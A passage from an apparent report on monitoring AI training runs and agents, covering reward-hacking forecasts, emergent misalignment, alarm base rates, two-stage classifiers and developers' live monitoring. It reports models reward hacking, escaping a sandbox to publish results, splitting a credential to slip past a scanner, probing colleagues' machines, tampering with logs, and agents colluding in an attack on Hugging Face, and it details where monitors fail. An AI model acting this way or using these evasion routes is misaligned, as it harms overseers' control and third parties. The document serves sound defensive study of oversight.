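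The perfect score is based on only 16 cases. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, which makes them easy to recognise, as EleutherAI acknowledges. The group chose the 10% level arbitrarily and tried no other, and it ranked the slopes without setting a threshold for raising an alarm. It also used supervised fine-tuning on worked examples instead of reinforcement learning, so the model never had to discover an exploit.

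EleutherAI's data also show a weakness in monitors that search the model's reasoning for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of the exploits at checkpoint 15 and 16.7% at checkpoint 44. The early exploits looked accidental, like the sorting example at step 40.

### Forecasting the onset before training starts

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the onset of reward hacking from a training plan. They define onset throughout as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. In their main setting, a model solves programming problems but can also earn the reward by writing its own tests.

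SimHack replaces the language model with a table. For each problem, the table contains the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. Each simulated step works as follows:

1. Select the problems that the training plan would use at this step.
2. Draw rollouts for each problem from its current probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities of all problems, including those not selected, using the outcomes.

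In simplified form, the update is

S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t) × S_t + β(B_t),

where S_t is the table at step t and B_t the rollouts just drawn. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β lets a rewarded hack on one problem make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns both from a few real runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, SimHack predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3% over eight new training plans. Estimating the median from five real runs of each plan gave an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies a lot between repeats. The initial hacking rate predicted the onset poorly, and some models that hacked more at the start reached it later.

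This forecast applies to a training plan, so it can't detect that a particular run is going wrong, but it could supply the prior probability of an onset that Shiryaev's rule needs. It works only for loopholes that somebody already knows how to detect, and only on problems from the same collection. An onset at half of all rollouts is also late for anyone who wants to prevent hacking altogether.

### Misalignment that spreads from narrow data

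Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The evidence for a usable warning of it is weaker than for reward hacking.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that scores on a test for vulnerable code rose above baseline first, and that broad misalignment may follow slightly later. The order comes from comparing curves, with no stated threshold for an alarm, and a slight lead leaves little time to act. A model trained on vulnerable code will learn to write it whether or not it becomes broadly misaligned, so anyone using the test as a warning would need to know how often scores rise without broad misalignment following. Some measures, including hallucination, rise with any fine-tuning. To control for this, the researchers subtracted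 the scores of a model trained on secure code.

Internal activations may be more specific. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5 models along a direction associated with a misaligned persona. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, insecure code moved the models 0.11 to 0.15 towards the persona, and secure code hardly moved them. Training all the weights moved them away from it. An alarm threshold chosen on LoRA runs could therefore fail to trigger during full fine-tuning, whatever the model was learning. These figures compare models before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show how early a warning would come.

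The outcome itself is hard to label. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen datasets and found large differences in susceptibility, with no clear relation to model size. It used only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences may be chance. To develop a monitor, researchers would need to track internal measures throughout fine-tuning and compare them with those from harmless runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes this experiment but leaves it to future work.

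### Continue, roll back or stop

After an alarm, a laboratory can continue the run while it does more tests, return to an earlier checkpoint, or abandon the run. Abandoning a healthy run can waste far more training time than noticing a real fault late. Suppose a run takes 100 days and the laboratory saves a checkpoint every day. If it notices a fault three days late, it returns to the last good checkpoint and loses at most four days. If it abandons a healthy run on day 60, it loses 60 days, at least as many as it would lose to fifteen such late detections.

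If leaving a real fault alone loses four days and an unnecessary rollback loses one, the rule from the section on stopping makes rolling back worthwhile when the risk of a real fault is above 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. Abandoning the run unnecessarily would lose 60 days, so it would require a risk above 60/(60 + 4), or about 94%. None of the monitors that Zhao and colleagues tested comes close to establishing a risk that high.

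Even for small runs, the paper's own figures show that stopping at every alarm from the trees would have saved the equivalent of 20 full budgets on the 100 failing runs but lost 34 on the 200 healthy ones. Every other monitor in the table would also have lost more than it saved. The trees would break even only if about 46% of runs failed. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a failed run that nobody is watching keeps wasting compute, and a laboratory can resume a healthy run from its last checkpoint. Pausing a run loses only idle time, so it is a much better first response than stopping the run permanently.

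Continuing a training run is sometimes right even when the warning is correct. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small experiment with a word game, a model began to exploit its reward during training but had stopped by the final checkpoint.

Rolling back works best for technical faults such as a jump in the loss. For reward hacking, a model checkpoint saved just before the visible onset may already be able to hack. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the correct reward partway through training, hacking subsided but the model could still explain the exploits, and hacking returned quickly when they restored the flawed reward. A laboratory that rolls back therefore also has to close the loophole or change the training plan. Changing the order of the problems can help. Deng and colleagues found that four orders chosen with SimHack delayed the onset by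 96.6% on average, compared with four standard ones. They warn against adding the monitor to the reward instead, because that risks the evasion described earlier.

If a model can act on outside systems while it trains, estimates of the damage from a failure should include harm to those systems as well as lost days. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo the harm if an agent breaks into somebody's server during a rollout, so the laboratory should cut off the agent's access at a much lower risk than would justify abandoning the run.

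## What an alarm is worth when misbehaviour is rare

If one run in 10,000 is failing, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

### The share of alarms that are true

Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate. A share bR of all runs are failing and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − b)F are healthy and raise one anyway. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

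bR / [bR + (1 − b)F].

Felicia and colleagues apply this formula to the monitors from StepShield's main test, using a base rate of 8.1%, the share of failing runs in their full test set. The last column repeats the calculation for a base rate of one failing run in 10,000.

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms, base rate 8.1% | True alarms, base rate 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
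| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 0.17% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% | 0.011% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by R/F. This ratio is about 17 for the judge, which is strong evidence, but when the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, failure is still very unlikely after an alarm. The ratio is 1.1 for the patterns, so an alarm raises the risk only from 8.1% to 8.9%, and a reviewer learns almost nothing from it.

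Even the 60% may be too high. Felicia and colleagues call their base rate conservative because agents fail more often in other benchmarks, but researchers often design such benchmarks to provoke failures. The judge's error rates also depend on the test. On the larger set of paired runs, its recall was 62% and its false-alarm rate was 36.4%, so only 13% of its alarms would be true at the same base rate.

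### A million runs

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, and 100 of them fail. At the rates in the table, the judge would raise about 56,000 false alarms and 95 true ones. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of one person's working time. This estimate is rough because the 5.6% false-alarm rate comes from six alarms in 108 healthy runs. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2.6% to 11.6%, or 26,000 to 116,000 false alarms.

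The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 healthy runs for half the alarms to be true. With δ = 0.1, E-valuator's threshold method would need about 24,000 healthy calibration runs to guarantee a rate that low.

Counting alarms doesn't reveal the base rate either. The judge would flag 5.609% of runs if 100 in a million were failing and 5.600% if none were, and nobody knows its false-alarm rate precisely enough to tell the two apart.

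### Adding a second check

A second monitor, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, could review every run that the first one flags. If the two monitors err independently, about 560 false alarms and 86 true ones would remain. Then 13% of the alarms would be true, and a person could check them all in 54 hours. However, the second monitor would miss nine or ten failures that the first one caught.

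Independence is a strong assumption, because if one monitor flags a healthy run, such as an authorised security test, another is likely to flag it too. If the second monitor wrongly flags 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 11,200 false alarms remain and fewer than 1% of the alarms are true. A company therefore has to measure the second monitor on runs that the first has flagged, not on ordinary healthy runs.

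Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a two-stage check in actual use. In this mode, a classifier decides whether to allow the company's coding agent to take risky actions, instead of the user. A fast filter first answers yes or no, and the classifier then reasons at length about anything the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
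| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

These rates are per action, not per run. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but loses about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The test included only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Both stages read the same user messages and tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

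Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains a better measure of how errors overlap. In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937. The testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it missed (5%). They would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding a human check of every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

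Checks that use different evidence should overlap less. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something. The company says this complements a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, since each can catch cases that look harmless to the other.

A later stage should also check any alarm the first stage raises. StepShield's combined monitor, which accepted every high-confidence result from the text patterns as final, had about eight times the false-alarm rate of the judge alone.

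### Choosing a response to match the risk

Besides doing nothing or stopping the run, a monitor can keep a detailed log, have another model check the run, or pause it until a person has looked at it.

Suppose a failure costs $10,000 if nobody prevents it, and stopping a healthy run wastes $500 of work. A person's review costs $20 and misses 5% of failures. A second opinion costs $0.10, has the error rates of the second monitor above, and leads to a review whenever it is unfavourable. If logging costs practically nothing, the cheapest response at a risk of r is:

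| Response | Expected cost | Cheapest when the risk is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log only | 10,000r | below 0.0035% |
| Second opinion | 0.30 + 1,468r | 0.0035% to 2% |
| Pause for a person | 20 + 500r | 2% to 48% |
| Stop | 500(1 − r) | above 48% |

The cost rule from the section on stopping considers only whether to raise an alarm or not, and would stop the run once the risk of misbehaviour reaches 4.8%. If the run can also be paused, stopping it outright is worthwhile only when the risk is at least ten times as high.

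In the million-run example, a run that the first monitor hasn't flagged has about a 0.0005% risk of misbehaviour, so logging is enough. One alarm raises the risk to 0.17%, which justifies a second opinion, and a second alarm raises it to 13%, which justifies a pause. No run has a high enough risk for an automatic stop.

The result depends heavily on how often the reviewer catches dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of them, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With a reviewer who catches 13.6%, stopping becomes better than pausing once the risk reaches about 5%. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code, and Anthropic was studying its own product. However, the company reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests.

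Auto mode uses graded responses. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason, and the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the program ends. A false alarm therefore usually causes only one retry, which makes a fairly low threshold practical.

### Beating the irreversible step

An alarm can prevent harm only if

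time from the alarm to the irreversible step > time the response takes.

Suppose each step of the billing run takes 20 seconds and the alarm comes right after the login at step 9. A reviewer who needs three minutes to read the alert and revoke the agent's access will finish at about step 18. By then the agent has copied the customer table, changed the records and started to clear the command history. If the monitor automatically pauses the run at step 9, the reviewer can take an hour without putting any data at risk, although the user has to wait.

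### What developers say about live monitoring

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes monitoring that the company added after trouble with an internal model built to work for long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub, following the benchmark's rules. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

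In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model, so the model split the credential in two and joined the pieces later. Because each step of such a sequence can look acceptable, the new monitor checks the whole sequence. If the model seems to be getting round a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let it continue.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and that the actions they missed were of low severity. But in one missed case, the model explored its owner's other machines and tried to enter other employees' machines, without a good reason. The July post gives no alarm rate or response time. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since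 been reducing unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were probably a nuisance.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives target times but still no alarm rate. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it pages several teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The two limits total an hour, about as long as the earlier model took to escape its sandbox. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it covers.

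OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer tolerates false alarms so that it misses little, and OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that this layer doesn't flag for further review. This sample can expose a kind of failure that the layer often misses, but will seldom find a rare one. In the million-run example, reviewing 5% of the unflagged runs would add 47,000 reviews and have about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of the five or so missed failures.

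OpenAI skips the first layer for reinforcement learning runs of the most advanced models and for internal use of its coding agent, Codex. A model reviews these at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, which matters because a persistent agent can do a lot of damage within one long turn.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new safeguards, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. It also reports that in a real incident in September, the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet, and a person began to review the alert three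 minutes later. Both alerts came too late to prevent an escape, but the first would have left ample time to prevent the breach. The replay is weaker evidence than the real incident because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the system. Replaying one attack also can't show how often the system would interrupt healthy runs.

Anthropic's published alarm rates are more informative, though they vary with the test. Besides an alarm rate of 0.4% on harmless actions, the company reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one block, but it doesn't separate true alarms from false ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones. By the test's figures, about 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier,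 because auto mode allows some kinds of action without checking them. The test varied how vague the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do, so its rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, though they show how much a miss rate can depend on the choice of cases.

### Behaviour visible only across runs

A monitor that checks runs one at a time can miss failures spread over many runs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments for the group. On its own, such a run could look like an ordinary failed attempt.

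Arora's statement that no agent looked suspicious individually fits poorly with this evidence. METR quotes agents reasoning openly about cheating, and reports that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. A monitor that read this reasoning could have flagged many single runs, but would not have revealed the scale of the attack or how the agents divided the work. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its report doesn't show what the existing monitors could have caught. The report also qualifies the earlier figure on altered logs, since at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with their records but METR found alterations in only about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small.

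Weak signs can become strong evidence when a monitor counts them across runs. Suppose a sign appears in 5% of healthy runs and 10% of coordinated ones. Seeing it in a single run only doubles the odds that the run is coordinated. In 1,200 healthy runs, it should appear about 60 times, with a standard deviation of about 7.5, so a count of 120 would be almost impossible by chance.

That calculation assumes the healthy runs are independent. Many of the agents METR studied had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and agents with the same faulty task may all behave oddly without coordinating. A high count is therefore a reason to investigate the batch, but it doesn't prove that the agents conspired.

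Counting refused requests across runs also helps detect small attempts spread over time. If agents make two refused requests to the same server in each of 300 runs, a limit of five per run never triggers an alarm, but a counter for that server reaches 600. Arora told The Indian Express that current monitors are likely to miss such slow, persistent attempts, as well as the use of authorised tools for unintended purposes. He added that when agents from different companies interact, no single company can see the whole exchange.

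After one confirmed failure, a company should treat related runs differently, because alarms from them are more likely to be true. If investigators think that 10% of the runs in the same batch may be failing, they can expect about 65% of the StepShield judge's alarms in that batch to be true, compared with 0.17% at the original base rate. Reviewing the related runs immediately could also be much cheaper than searching old records later. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's review of recent incidents covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.
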